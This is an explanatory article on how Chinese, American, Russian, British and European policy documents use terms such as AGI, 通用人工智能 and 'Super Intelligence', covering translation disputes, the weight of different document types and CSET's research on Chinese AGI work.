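# Artificial general intelligence as a stated goal of national AI programmes, and how researchers interpret it

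## What "general intelligence" means in a government document

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, from drafting a contract to planning an experiment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have long presented it as their goal, and governments took it up later. Since 2023 China's leaders have encouraged work on 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), which some translators render as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI". In the United States, a commission that advises Congress has urged a national programme to build AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

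Researchers disagree about what such statements commit anyone to. They disagree partly about facts, such as budgets and computer chips, but much of the disagreement starts with what the words mean.

### The basic terms

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a phone's speech recogniser, which can transcribe a dictated sentence but cannot reply to it. *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”* (Xu, 2024) contains a Chinese translation of her *Science* essay and a reply to it.

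General-purpose AI can be used for many different tasks, whether or not it does them as well as a person. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, already fits this description. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists customer service, therapy, disinformation and creative writing among the model's uses.

AGI adds the human benchmark, and definitions differ on where to set it. Mitchell quotes two. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, means a system that can do nearly any cognitive task a person can. OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A machine that did most paid work but could not learn an unfamiliar board game from a child's explanation would meet OpenAI's standard and fail Hassabis's. The choice of definition also affects whether AGI is still in the future. HKU's glossary entry for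 interpreters, *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*, illustrates the term with a February 2026 press report about academics who argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists.

Policy documents use "strong AI" roughly as a synonym for AGI, but in philosophy it is the claim that a suitably programmed machine would have a mind. The philosopher John Searle gave the claim that name in order to attack it. A program that could do all of a judge's work would be strong AI in the policy sense, but Searle's question of whether it understood the cases would remain open.

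A machine as good as a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant might qualify as AGI, but a superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Official writers do not always distinguish between the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as the same thing.

The American term "Super Intelligence" has a much wider meaning. The White House introduced it in the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order applies the name to everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set,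 including spam filters.

### Where the terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race among major powers. He defined AGI as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", able to reason with general knowledge and usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

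Hardly anyone took up the phrase at the time. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He had also considered "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, but it clashed with Searle's meaning and implied that every existing system was "weak". Goertzel did not think the new name was perfect either, since no real intelligence is completely general.

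The Chinese term came from the same small circle. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described its origin in an interview with Kuo for *The Diplomat*. Pei Wang, a colleague of Goertzel's, proposed 通用人工智能 for the concept Goertzel was calling AGI. Goertzel later admitted he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but he kept "AGI" because he thought people might misread the acronym GAI.

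So Wang meant the phrase as an equivalent of AGI. A Chinese official who uses it twenty years later may mean something else, because its words also have ordinary meanings.

### Why the Chinese phrase has more than one translation

The phrase has three parts:

| Chinese | Pinyin | Literal sense |
|---|---|---|
| 通用 | tongyong | general; for common or universal use |
| 人工 | rengong | man-made, artificial |
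| 智能 | zhineng | intelligence |

In 通用人工智能, the second and third parts together, 人工智能, are the everyday Chinese word for AI, so a reader naturally takes the whole phrase to mean AI for general use. 通用 is also the word for a part that fits many machines. The English term instead brings to mind the general intelligence of a human being, because "general" stands next to "intelligence".

Chinese can follow the English word order for "artificial general intelligence", as in 人工通用智能, but Hannas and colleagues found that order far less common. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the more common phrase refers to more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, equal or exceed human intelligence. But Hannas and Chang later told Kuo that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

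The two senses also overlap in the technical literature. Xu, a doctoral researcher in the field, explains that AGI researchers adopted "general" to contrast with systems built for a single domain, so for them "general intelligence" already includes general purpose. If Xu is right, a translator who chooses one English phrase loses part of the Chinese term's meaning.

Context only partly clarifies what the term means. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the state-run *Economic Daily* defined it as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The definition contains no human benchmark, but autonomy and creativity are more than an office tool would need. CSET's translators faced a similar difficulty with Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, a press interview with the head of the Beijing Institute for General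 Artificial Intelligence. They chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system and not one that resembles human cognition. That may well be right for most writers, but it is an odd fit for Zhu, who in the same interview asks for machines that can complete unlimited tasks, notice for themselves what needs doing and act on their own values. He also promotes a test that draws on the developmental testing of infants.

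Chinese specialists do not agree on what the term means either. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of general artificial intelligence"), Liu complains that technical writing on the subject has no consistent definition or measure, and urges policymakers to examine carefully whose version they are hearing.

### How much weight a document carries

How much a phrase matters depends on the type of document it appears in. The table lists the main types, with the Chinese government's own documents in rough order of the issuer's rank.

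| Document | Who issues it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo meeting readout | The Communist Party's top two dozen officials | Sets direction for party and state; carries no budget and no legal detail |
| Five-year plan | The party's Central Committee proposes it; the legislature adopts it | Guides all of government for five years |
| State Council plan | China's cabinet | Directs ministries and local governments in one field |
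| Ministry funding call | A ministry or science agency | Offers money for stated topics; binds those who accept it |
| City measures | A municipal government | Commit the city's own agencies and subsidies |
| US executive order | The president | Binds federal agencies, within existing law |
| US commission's recommendation | An advisory body | Binds nobody |
| Institute's mission statement | The institute | Binds nobody outside it |

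In China, higher-ranking policy documents tend to be less detailed. Ahrens (2013), in *China's Industrial Policymaking Process*, describes central legislation as often vague, which leaves ministries and local governments to interpret it and write the rules that give it effect. In *Read the CCP's policy priorities* (2025), the think tank MERICS similarly says that the party sets the outline of a policy and the state fills in the details. A single sentence from the Politburo can therefore matter a great deal while specifying almost nothing. Its importance shows when other bodies repeat it and act on it, so MERICS advises readers to look for themes that recur across meetings, documents and leaders' speeches within a short period.

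Five-year plans go through the most elaborate version of this sequence. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Five-Year Plan Focuses on Industrial System and Opening Up* (2026), the drafters of the current plan held more than 50 symposiums and compiled nearly 70,000 suggestions. The CCP Central Committee's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) came out in October 2025, and the state news agency published the full outline the following March. The stated purpose of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* is to set out the state's strategic intentions and the priorities of government work. A phrase that remains in the text after this process is unlikely to be one official's whim, but the many contributors may understand it differently.

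Documents from lower levels of government use more concrete language. In the weeks after the Politburo first promoted general AI in April 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures that, in Heide's account, served as implementation guidelines. They named a cloud company and a supercomputing centre that would pool and subsidise computing power for developers of large models. A ministry's funding call can be even more informative, because it shows which research problems officials will pay for. Local officials also have reasons to borrow the national leadership's vocabulary. As Ahrens notes, the party has a key role in appointments, and reviews of ministers for promotion indirectly check the policies they wrote. A fashionable term in a ministry or city document may therefore reflect either a technical plan or simply deference to the leadership.

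American documents do not form a hierarchy of this kind. An executive order binds only the agencies under the president. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the September order exempts old rules, contracts and grants and applies only as far as the law allows. The order leaves the statutory definition of AI in place, though it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. California's governor responded with an order that keeps the term "artificial intelligence" in state use. A commission's recommendation has even less force than an executive order, since Congress may ignore it and only Congress can appropriate the money.

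Mission statements are the least constrained. An institute can put general intelligence in its name even if no one else in government has endorsed the goal. State backing makes the name somewhat more significant, because officials approved or paid for the institute, but they may have understood its purpose differently.

### Wording, intent, money and results

People arguing about national AGI programmes often conflate four questions that need different kinds of evidence: what a text says, what its authors intend, what the state funds, and what researchers have achieved. Careful reading in the original language answers the first. Intent has to be inferred from consistency over time and from what officials do when a choice requires them to give something up. Budgets, grants and chip orders show what the state funds, and tests of working systems show what researchers have achieved.

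In 2023, the Politburo's readout said that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". Heide saw the readout and the Beijing city government's measures as a clear shift towards the technical approach of DeepMind and OpenAI. That is a reasonable inference about method, because the city was plainly backing large models. It does not establish the goal, because cheap computing power helps a firm that wants to sell chatbots to factories just as much as a laboratory that wants to match the human mind. Neither the readout nor the subsidy is evidence that any Chinese system had become more general.

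The American case shows even more clearly that official wording can change while the technology stays the same. The president's September order moved the official vocabulary from AI past AGI to superintelligence. The Department of Energy then announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but Giella found that half of the 12 listed projects still had "AI" in their titles. Readers who wouldn't infer an American superintelligence programme from that word alone should be equally careful with 通用 in a Chinese plan.

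A government may also pursue AGI while saying little about it, and a programme without results may still have been sincere. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that Chinese officials' public statements are more cautious than the American debate and seldom discuss AGI as a concept, and that outsiders fill the gap with guesses, including a hidden Manhattan Project.

Researchers take three views of government documents that name "general intelligence" as a goal. The AGI reading is that the state is pursuing human-level AI. The general-purpose reading is that the state wants versatile AI for use throughout the economy. Proponents of the third view are less concerned with what governments mean and argue that AGI is the wrong goal for a public programme in any country.

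## What governments have written about general intelligence

China's main national documents mention general intelligence in four short passages over nine years. American texts range from a call for a new Manhattan Project to a law that sets up a committee, and several of the most important do not mention AGI. Arguments about what these governments want rest on this small body of text.

### One research topic in China's 2017 plan

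China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan's overall aim is to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The phrase 通用人工智能 (general AI) appears once, in a box of topics for basic research. The last topic under "big data intelligence theory" is data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). The topics listed before it include reasoning about language and images, and making decisions with incomplete information.

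English readers of the plan are likely to miss the phrase. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), a translation by four China specialists, gives the topic as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". "Common" is a defensible translation of 通用, but "data models" looks like a slip, with 数学 (mathematics) mistaken for the similar-looking 数据 (data). The translators also used "general" for a different Chinese word. Their heading "Key General Technologies" translates 共性技术, technologies that many applications share, so searching the English text for "general" finds the wrong passages.

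The plan does compare machines with people elsewhere. The State Council wanted research on "hybrid" intelligence, in which people and machines work together, and hoped for systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It also wanted sensors that outdo human senses and brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning. An AGI researcher would recognise these ambitions, but the drafters assigned them to separate research fields and did not use them to explain what 通用人工智能 means.

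None of the plan's dated targets concerns general AI. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when related industries were to be worth ten times as much. The scientific targets are less precise. By 2025 China was to have made breakthroughs in AI that learns autonomously, and by 2030 further breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Swarm intelligence means problem-solving by large groups of people or machines.

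### The Politburo and the local programmes of 2023

The phrase reached the top of the Communist Party on 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Heide's translation, the Politburo also said that officials should build an "innovation ecosystem" around general AI and take care to prevent risks. The sentence appears in the readout of a meeting on the economy, in a passage on industrial policy, just after a sentence about electric vehicles, charging points and the power grid. The Politburo did not define the term, set a date or give any ministry the job.

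Heide correctly described the 2023 readout as the first from the Politburo to promote general AI, and correctly noted that the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mentioned general systems. The State Council had already named general AI in the 2017 plan, but only as one research topic, which is not enough to call AGI a goal of the plan.

Local governments began using the term within weeks. Beijing's city government put it in the titles of two documents, a set of measures to promote "general artificial intelligence innovation and development" and a plan for industrial partnerships. The documents mostly offer practical help to companies and institutes that train large models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The city described their need for computing power as "urgent" and planned to draw on spare capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It set up a trading platform for training data and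 a "data partnership" with nine initial members, and considered opening more of its own records to developers.

The Beijing measures also contain a research agenda. The city wanted work on more efficient algorithms, the theory of reasoning and autonomous systems, and it was willing to back alternatives to large models. The Chinese text describes these alternatives as new paths to general AI and names three: general agents, embodied intelligence (AI that controls a robot or other body) and brain-inspired intelligence. The city would have had little reason to ask for any of these if it only wanted office chatbots. But it did not define when a system would count as general, so readers cannot tell from the measures when one of the paths would have succeeded.

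City officials also included a section on safety. They wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for models, and they required security assessments for any model with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the power to sway public opinion on a large scale. Heide was struck by the officials' interest in "intent alignment", research on making AI systems do what people mean them to do, which was then mainly a concern of Western AI laboratories.

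Anhui, an inland province where the speech-recognition company iFlytek is based, used stronger language. Its action plan for general AI, covering 2023 to 2025, aimed to lead the country into the "era of general AI" (通用人工智能时代). If the province meant human-level AI, it had about two years to get there. The rest of the plan covers computing power, open data, leading large models, applications and attracting companies, all of which a province could hope to deliver in that time. The title of Shanghai's measures for the same three years refers to "large models" (大模型) rather than general AI.

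### From "AI+" to the 2026 five-year plan

The biggest AI document from China's State Council since 2017, the Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "Artificial Intelligence Plus" Action, does not mention general AI. The action, usually shortened to "AI+", is named after "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy to bring offline business online. The Opinions were issued in August 2025 and cover six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation.

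The targets in the Opinions are for the use of AI. They call for adoption of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have entered a "new stage of intelligent economy and society" by 2035 (translation by Geopolitechs). Intelligent terminals include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and household devices. An agent is a program that can carry out a multi-step task without instructions at each step. The State Council did not explain how to measure an adoption rate across such different things.

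The Opinions come closest to discussing general intelligence in a paragraph on basic models, which supports "multi-path technology exploration", new model designs, more efficient training and better performance on complex tasks. Both a laboratory working on AGI and a company that wants a cheaper customer-service bot could apply for help under any of these headings.

The phrase "general AI" returned in March 2026, in the outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. The party's proposal for the plan, published the previous October, had not used the phrase, so someone added it during drafting. It appears in a section on improving AI models. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation made for a project on Chinese legal reform, the sentence encourages innovation in AI that handles text, images and sound together, as well as in agents, embodied intelligence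 and swarm intelligence, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

Two contributors to DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) translated the same clause differently. Paul Triolo, who had helped to translate the 2017 plan, wrote that the outline calls on China to explore the development of "artificial general intelligence". Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, gave the Chinese characters and translated them as "general-purpose AI". Readers of the three English versions published that year could form three different ideas of what China had promised to explore.

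The next sentence of the outline uses the same adjective in a more ordinary way. It calls for "general-purpose large language models" to develop together with models built for particular industries, and for valuable applications to drive their improvement. Here "general-purpose" can only mean versatile, because the sentence contrasts these models with ones for a single industry. The drafters may have meant the adjective the same way in both sentences. But they may have meant something different by general AI, since they listed it separately from the models already in use and treated the way to it as something still to discover.

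The outline has a second mention, which tends to get less attention than the two translations of the first. A box of planned breakthroughs in frontier science says that China will "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", but the line comes at the end of an item on brain science, after the study of cognition and new treatments for brain diseases. The same box has a separate item on AI, which covers chips, basic software, model design, algorithms whose decisions people can interpret, and data security. The clearest promise to build something general is therefore part of the brain-research programme, and the outline does not describe what the system should be able to do.

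Neither passage includes a number, although the outline gives figures for other goals, such as 500,000 base stations for an improved form of 5G. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, counted 52 mentions of AI in the outline, compared with six in the previous five-year plan. Much of the AI material concerns "AI+", which has its own chapter and a box listing uses from crop breeding to disaster relief and help with diagnosis in primary care. Costigan also pointed out that the government's annual work report, which was delivered the same month and lists tasks for 2026, did not mention AGI.

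### American texts before "Super Intelligence"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but has no power to carry out its proposals, made an AGI programme the first recommendation in its annual report. It urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating for supplies, which means a contractor's order takes precedence over others.

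The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of this definition describes what most writers call superintelligence. The commission named no sum and no completion date, so Congress would have had to decide what to build and how much to spend.

President Trump's first AI order of his second term set a different aim. It makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, the economy and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Dominance means being ahead of other countries, which is possible at any level of the technology. The order takes its definition of AI from section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. The same passage reappeared in September 2026 under another name.

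The order also gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. *America's AI Action Plan* came out in July 2025 and does not mention AGI. It is mainly about lifting regulation, building data centres and power plants, and selling American AI abroad. A White House fact sheet from June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, summarises the plan as a call to find and remove "onerous regulations". In the DigiChina forum, Chorzempa compared the action plan with the Chinese five-year plan and found similar language about winning, including the American goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The largest difference he saw was in the role of the state, which is much more active in the Chinese text.

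In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention AGI. It directs the energy secretary to set up an American Science and Security Platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data and AI models, so that researchers can test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The order sets several deadlines, including 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem.

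Congress did name AGI a month later, in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. The act required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study what rival countries are doing and which lines of research could lead to AGI, including larger models, agents and chips modelled on nerve cells. It must also propose how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The act is the firmest American text on AGI because it is law and sets deadlines. It requires a study, but does not include the national programme that the commission had proposed a year earlier.

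### The "Super Intelligence" order

In September 2026, Trump proposed a new American name for AI at the United Nations General Assembly, where, Stanciuc reports, he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first got 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The new name appeared in an executive order signed on 29 September, about a week after the speech. The order cites no other consultation.

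The immediate objection was that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing technical term, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer published a few days before the order. The administration writes the term as two capitalised words, while researchers write "superintelligence", which distinguishes the two in print but not in speech.

The order's reasons concern the most advanced systems. According to the passages Giella quotes, today's "frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence; they "unlock new forms of creativity" and have begun to represent a "new era of Super Intelligence". Someone who read only this part would conclude that the government meant a particular class of very capable machines.

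The definition of Super Intelligence is much wider. It covers the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3), the same passage that Trump's order of January 2025 used to define AI. Congress wrote that passage in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and it includes programs that predict tomorrow's electricity demand. The label for such programs changed from artificial intelligence to Super Intelligence between 28 and 30 September, although their function stayed the same.

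Lawyers at the firm Wiley read the order the same way, telling clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that it changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. The practical worry for companies was that international technical standards, state laws and firms' own compliance rules all use "AI", so a contractor may soon have to show that its AI policy satisfies a federal requirement about SI.

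Congress could still make a substantive change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a federal definition of Super Intelligence and consider changes to the legal definition of AI. Wiley expected any new definition to affect several laws, including those authorising AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. A high threshold, such as performance beyond human experts, would give the government a real category of superintelligence for the first time, but it would exclude most of the systems that agencies now call SI.

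No draft appears to have become public, so it is unclear whether Kratsios met the 28 November deadline. In the first week of December, Giella was still using the 2020 wording to define Super Intelligence. On 4 December, Trump defended the name on other grounds, saying "It's not artificial, it's super" and adding that it might sometimes be "too super".

Reactions to the name split partly along party lines. On 30 September, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a counter-order that required state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted in December that Congress would not use SI either, except for a language model that had reached superintelligence or come close to it. His exception in effect keeps the researchers' meaning.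 Trump described people who still said "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy".

Federal agencies mostly complied, but not consistently. On its web page for Pax Silica, an international agreement on the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the agreement its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes voluntary AI standards, announced it was updating its communications to include the new term. Neither case involved a new programme or kind of system.

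In the same period, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to outlaw "Artificial Superintelligence", a term they used very differently from the official Washington text that had counted spam filters as "Super Intelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity". The first test would ban a machine that only equalled people, so their superintelligence is what most researchers call AGI.

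On 26 September, before Trump had signed anything, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This is stock diplomatic language, and the ministry did not treat the new name as a sign of an American breakthrough or a new race.

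### Russia, Britain and the European Union

Russia put human-like general intelligence into a national strategy earlier and more explicitly than China did. Its strategy for AI up to 2030, which President Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019, discusses "universal (strong) artificial intelligence", a system that could, like a person, solve various tasks, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. The strategy describes this as a difficult scientific problem and warns that solving it could do harm as well as good. It calls for research on promising methods that might lead to such a system, but sets no date for achieving it.

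In February 2024, Putin approved a revised version whose list of definitions describes strong AI as a type of AI that can perform various tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions without human help. A capable software agent of 2026 can do all three to some degree, so this definition is easier to satisfy than the original, which compared AI with a human being.

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose aims conflict with those of people. A state can evidently write about AGI, and spend money on the subject, without wanting to build it.

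"General-purpose AI", one English translation of 通用人工智能, is close to a term in European Union law. The AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not compare models with humans, and companies were already selling models that met it when the law passed. Translators who use "general-purpose AI" therefore give European readers a term with a settled legal meaning that the Chinese drafters did not intend.

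### The texts side by side

The last column covers only what a document attaches to general intelligence itself or, for the September order, to Super Intelligence. Most of these documents contain targets for other things.

| Document | Term used | Target, budget or date |
|---|---|---|
| China: State Council AI plan, July 2017 | 通用人工智能, once, as a research topic | None |
| China: Politburo readout, April 2023 | 通用人工智能 | None |
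| Beijing city measures, 2023 | 通用人工智能, in the title | Subsidised computing for model developers; no date for general AI |
| Anhui action plan, 2023 | 通用人工智能, in the title | "Era of general AI" by 2025 |
| Shanghai measures, 2023 | "Large models" in the title | None |
| China: "AI+" Opinions, August 2025 | None | None; the targets are for adoption |
| China: 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 通用人工智能; "brain-inspired general intelligence system" | None beyond the plan's end in 2030 |
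| US: commission's recommendation, November 2024 | AGI | Asks for funding; no sum or date |
| US: AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | None |
| US: Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | None | None; the deadlines are for a computing platform |
| US: defence act for fiscal 2026 | AGI | Committee by April 2026, report by January 2027 |
| US: executive order, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence", for all AI | 60 days to draft a definition |
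| Russia: AI strategy, 2019, revised 2024 | "Universal (strong)" AI | None beyond the strategy's end in 2030 |
| UK: National AI Strategy, September 2021 | AGI, as a risk | None |

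## The case that China is pursuing AGI in the full sense

China's national documents contain little about general intelligence, so people who think the country is pursuing human-level AI have to find much of their evidence elsewhere. They look at how Chinese scientists use the term, what those scientists publish, which institutes the state has helped to found, and what company founders tell interviewers and investors.

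William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have argued the longest that China is pursuing AGI in the full sense. Hannas used to be the CIA's senior expert on publicly available Chinese material. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) described a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" in AI by modelling human cognition. Most of their later work adds detail to that account.

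### The argument from language

Hannas and Chang regard the dispute over translation as a distraction. They told Kuo that "both sides are talking the same endgame," since writers use 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably in the thousands of Chinese documents their team has studied. They loosely define AGI as a machine's ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can.

This is a stronger claim than Hannas and colleagues made in 2022, when they thought the Chinese phrase set no human standard. They called it "irrelevant" whether the research led to human-level AI, because software that could act creatively in unfamiliar situations would have a comparable effect on China's power. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025) defines general AI as a hypothetical state in which computers reach or exceed human skill at most or all tasks.

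They may have changed their minds as they read more. But interchangeable use does not show which sense the two terms share. A Chinese company that puts "AGI" in parentheses after 通用人工智能 could be using the English acronym as loosely as the Chinese phrase.

An article in the Chinese army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, is better evidence because it includes a definition. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) spells out 通用人工智能 once and then uses the English acronym, which an editor's note explains as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Rong and Hu both work at China's National Defence University, and Hu, who has held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They ask whether commanders could give AGI the authority to fire weapons and whether people could control it at all, questions that would not arise about a customer-service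 bot.

Yet Rong and Hu also describe large language models as "a representative form of AGI", so they don't keep to the strict definition even within a single newspaper page. They were also discussing a technology that someone might build, not announcing a programme to build it. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up. Later Chinese military writing on AI turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

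### What 850 research papers show

In *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which CSET published in July 2023, Hannas, Chang and two colleagues investigated whether Chinese scientists who talked about general AI were actually doing research on it. They use "cognitive AI" for attempts to emulate human thinking, with or without copying the brain.

The team started from a dozen areas where AI seemed stuck or where ideas from human cognition might help. These included common-sense reasoning, memory, self-awareness, artificial emotion, learning from a few examples and neuromorphic chips. They then searched large databases, including China's main commercial archive of academic journals, using terms in Chinese and English.

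They then used a points system to select roughly the most interesting third of the results. A paper needed three points to qualify. It received two if a specialist approved it, and one each for appearing in a highly ranked journal, having national-level funding, being cited often and being downloaded often. The team also searched for more papers by the same authors and in several other ways, and removed any that seemed off-topic. They ended up with 850 papers by scientists affiliated with Chinese institutions, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

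The papers covered every area on the list, and another 61 discussed AGI without addressing a specific problem. More than 2,000 people contributed. Peking University accounted for 153 papers, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation for 152 and Tsinghua University for 139. American institutions appeared on 66, often because of one laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The CSET team concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

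They also reported that five Beijing institutions produced 70% of the collection. This is probably too high, because the figure is the sum of the institutions' separate totals, and a paper with authors at both Peking University and Tsinghua appears to count twice.

A larger problem is that the team searched for papers that resembled steps toward AGI. They left out thousands on self-driving cars, drones, facial recognition and similar applications, and they acknowledge that their collection does not represent Chinese AI research as a whole. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the expert judgements used to select the papers.

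There is no foreign comparison either. Many of the categories are standard topics in AI, and the same search terms would probably turn up hundreds of papers from American or German universities. Work on teaching a robot to cross a warehouse would count as research on "embodiment" even if the researchers had never thought about AGI.

To link the scientists' interests to the state's intentions, the CSET team relied on the 2017 plan, which they describe as announcing China's intent to create AGI. That is a lot to read into one research topic in the plan. The papers show that China has many people capable of working on AGI, but not that the government has set them the goal of building it. A science foundation may fund work on machine memory for the same reason it funds work on superconductors.

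Their evidence of what Chinese scientists believe is more persuasive. Hannas and colleagues report a 2020 survey of Chinese AI researchers in which 74% said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI. Some scientists who believe in AGI are close to government. Xu Bo, who directed the Institute of Automation and chaired a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that general AI "has always been a dream in the technology world".

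### An institute founded to build AGI

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the strongest evidence that China is pursuing AGI in the full sense. It opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the national ministries of science and education. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. It has room for 1,000 staff and works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities. In October 2022 it became the host of China's only national key laboratory of general AI.

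The director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision specialist who ran a research centre at UCLA for 18 years. CSET reports that, in statements to high-level state bodies, he compared the project's importance to that of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. A director seeking support has good reason to make such a comparison, and it is not evidence that officials agreed with him.

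Zhu's approach to AGI differs from the one behind ChatGPT. Large language models learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text, and developers have improved them mostly by adding data and computing power. Zhu compares the results to parrots, which can repeat many words, and thinks the aim should be something like a crow, which pursues its own goals in the real world. His slogan for this alternative is "small data, big tasks". The parrot and crow comparison comes from BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("*Science* magazine reports a Chinese team's AGI breakthrough"), which reprints a March 2025 feature that BIGAI and Peking University sponsored.

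The theory behind the slogan describes any intelligent agent by three components. C is the cognitive architecture it uses to reason and make decisions, U is a set of functions representing its ability to understand and act in its surroundings, and V is a set of values that motivate it. Zhu treats each possible agent as a point in the space these components define, so learning moves the agent from one point to another.

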